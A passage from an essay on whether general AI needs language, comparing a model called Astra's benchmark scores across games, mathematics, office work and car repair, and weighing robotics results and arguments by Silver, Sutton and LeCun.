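However, Astra may have used something like language to do it. For each game, it invented a compact shorthand for objects, coordinates and rules, which it used in its notes. One note recorded the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and which way it faced. Lupyan and colleagues would expect such labels to help. But nobody tested a version of Astra that had never learned a language, so its notes can't show that language was necessary. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of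 the real world.

### Work in offices and garages

Astra's results on ordinary work are much less impressive. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found Astra weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning across long documents. Astra also fell in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The customer support result matters most for the entailment claim because the work involves dealing with people. Astra apparently got worse at helping customers while getting much better at mathematics and unfamiliar games, though the result doesn't show why.

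No company's model leads on every test. ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも* reports Google's own figures for Gemini 4 Argon, a model announced around the start of October 2026. Argon scored 68.9% to Astra's 63.1% on an index of knowledge work, but 55.0% to Astra's 65.5% on a software engineering test. Argon had the best score on a benchmark of legal work, but that score was only 19.6%, according to HK01's *Gemini 4 Argon｜輸出百萬Token半價腰斬對手 跑分屠榜深度解釋*.

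| Test | Task | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Learn the same kind of games with only its own notes to look back on | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench | Complete business tasks across several applications | 41.4% |
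| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Carry out legal work | 5.4% |

The percentages are not on a common scale. A score of 5% on a very strict test may reflect more skill than 95% on an easy one, so the table can't show how far Astra's legal ability falls short of its mathematical ability.

The scoring method matters most for long tasks. OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the 2024 desktop test, has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average of more than 250 steps per task, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Full scoring counts a task only if the agent gets everything right, while partial scoring gives credit for the parts it completed. An agent that did nine tenths of every task would score 90% under partial scoring and zero under full scoring.

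Both scores are useful for judging generality. An agent with a high partial score and a low full score has most of the skills a job requires but can't yet do the job unsupervised. Typical failures in OSWorld 2.0 include losing track of a constraint and not checking the final result, and good office workers are valued largely for avoiding such mistakes. Small differences between published scores mean little, though, because test conditions vary. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results for only the 82 tasks that work offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 but lets its agent type commands as well as click, unlike most of the official baselines.

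FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* describes a more recent test, in car repair. In November 2026, the company Partly published a comparison of its specialized model, Interpreter 3, with leading general models. Each model had to name the exact variant of a car from its identification number. Interpreter 3 was right for 19 cars in 20, and the best general model for 4 in 20. Human experts were wrong on their first attempt for only 18 of 250 cars. The general models could search the web, but Interpreter 3 had been trained on data licensed from manufacturers.

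The seller of the winning system partly designed the test, so the exact gap deserves some suspicion. Even so, the experiments on filtered training data suggested that general competence can't supply missing facts. Much human work depends on knowing such facts. A fairer test of general ability would give the general models the same manufacturers' data and measure how quickly they caught up.

### Robots

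Robots remain well behind software agents. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs competed to control a simulated robot through fifty household tasks, such as tidying and preparing food. The winning program scored about 26%, with credit for partly completed tasks. It had thousands of recordings of people operating the robot to learn from. Newer systems may well do better, and Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that AI models already help to direct machines in warehouses, factories and laboratories. But no robot can yet do the housework in an unfamiliar home as reliably as an ordinary adult.

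This gap is a problem for a strong version of the entailment claim. If intelligence in general brought physical skill with it, a system that solved research problems in mathematics ought to be good at loading a dishwasher. A defender could reasonably reply that the system lacks practice and a suitable body, but that means giving up the strong version of the claim for a weaker one.

Language training seems to help robots. In 2023, Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on recordings of robot movements, represented as tokens. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-2 was also far larger and had learned from pictures as well as words, so the comparison doesn't show how much language contributed. It does show that knowledge from the web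 can carry over to physical tasks, which favours the deep world over the contingent one.

### Experience as an alternative to text

Some researchers think language is the wrong foundation, or at least one that cannot help machines advance much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that human data are running out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and science. They argued that the most valuable discoveries lie beyond what people already know, so a system can't learn them by imitating people.

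"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes agents that learn over months or years from the effects of their own actions. A health agent, for instance, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. The paper's example of this method is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by attempting proofs and having a computer check them.

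They also warn that a machine that learns by imitating people preserves their mistakes. If it had learned to reason from human writing of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have corrected itself only by testing its predictions against the world.

This argument concerns how far human data can take a machine, and it is compatible with learning language first. Silver and Sutton expect their agents to talk with people and use their feedback. Sutton was more critical in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world against which to judge its actions. He thought that anyone who understood how a squirrel's mind works would be most of the way to understanding a human one, and he called language a thin veneer. This is close to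 the independence claim. The studies of octopuses and apes give it some support, but only people have built up mathematics over generations, and they did so with the help of language.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, objects to text for a different reason: he thinks it contains too little information about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. They would predict a simplified description of the future instead of every pixel, because nobody can predict the movement of every leaf on a tree.

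The comparison of bytes probably exaggerates how little information text carries. Most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, whereas a page of writing contains things someone thought worth recording. Children born blind also grow up to be intelligent, as Turing's example of Helen Keller suggests. LeCun's point is more convincing for physical skills, because text leaves out most of the information they require.

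### Forecasts that reality has tested

LeCun has also argued that language models can't manage long answers, because errors accumulate. If a model has a fixed chance e of an irreversible mistake at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error at each step, e, is 1%, a model would complete a 30-step task 74% of the time but a 250-step task only 8% of the time. This may partly explain why long desktop tasks are hard. But the idea that compounding errors limit language models in general has held up poorly, because reasoning models learned to notice and correct many of their own mistakes. A model that solves research problems in mathematics, for example, has to complete a long argument without a fatal error.

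A more specific forecast failed sooner. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you push a table with an object on it, the object moves too, and that no text explains this. He said that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. That refutes the forecast as he made it, but it doesn't settle whether text could teach a robot to push a table without spilling coffee on it.

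Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. It acknowledges that Astra's results disproved this within about six months. ARC Prize now observes that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn reports that the company says it succeeded, by its own measurements. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours. The company also aims to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that needs much less supervision.

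Pachocki expects language models to keep generalizing. Based on internal results, he thinks the next few years could bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023, with the systems doing more and more of their own development. Outsiders can't examine those results, and he works for a company that sells the models. Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue as long as growing revenue and investment pay for the data and computing power. But if progress is contingent on this spending, developers will have to pay for every gain on every benchmark.

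Most of the forecasts that have failed underestimated systems built on language, which is a reason to doubt the next claim of this kind. But those forecasts were about what such systems could never do. Silver and Sutton mainly claim that learning from experience will eventually matter more than human data, and that claim has not failed. The record supports them in one respect, because reinforcement learning has become a large part of how developers produce reasoning models. It gives less support for doing without text, since those models all learned from text first.

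### A record of one heavily funded route

All the leading general systems learned from human text, but companies chose where to spend their money, so this record does not show that nothing else works. According to Pachocki, OpenAI sought much more computing power in response to the results of 2017 and concentrated its research on a few directions that it could scale up. OpenAI also trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019, mainly through reinforcement learning in simulation, but closed its robotics team soon afterwards. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, explained that the company could make faster progress where data were plentiful.

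That was a decision about costs, and nobody has since spent as much on robotics or self-play as on language models. DeepMind's AdA, for example, was still improving when its experiments ended.

The history of neural networks shows the risk of reading too much into such a record. For decades most AI researchers regarded them as a dead end. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto used two ordinary gaming graphics cards to train a network that easily won a major image-recognition competition, and the field changed direction within a few years. Someone judging by the leading systems of 2010 would have concluded that neural networks did not work. But many other neglected ideas stayed neglected because they were worse.

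The strengths and weaknesses of today's systems also reflect what their developers chose to work on. Pachocki writes that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to measure. He also says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more effort, but has put other goals first. Systems may therefore be weak at negotiation or housework because these skills are hard for them, because nobody has found a good way to score the skills, or because nobody has yet tried very hard to improve them.

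For the same reason, Pachocki thinks machine intelligence is not directly comparable with human intelligence. He finds it increasingly difficult to say how capable systems are as they overtake people in more respects. Astra's scores illustrate this difficulty. Its weaknesses count against calling it AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but someone worried about its ability to break into computers would learn little from how well it handles customers.

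Modern models learn from pictures, computer programs, the results of their own actions and human ratings, as well as from text. Their success shows that a combination that includes language can produce very broad abilities, but not how much language contributed. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of system he proposed. If that company or another spent as much on learning from video and action as the leading laboratories spend on language models, and still produced narrow systems, that would be much stronger evidence that general intelligence needs language than the success of language models has been.
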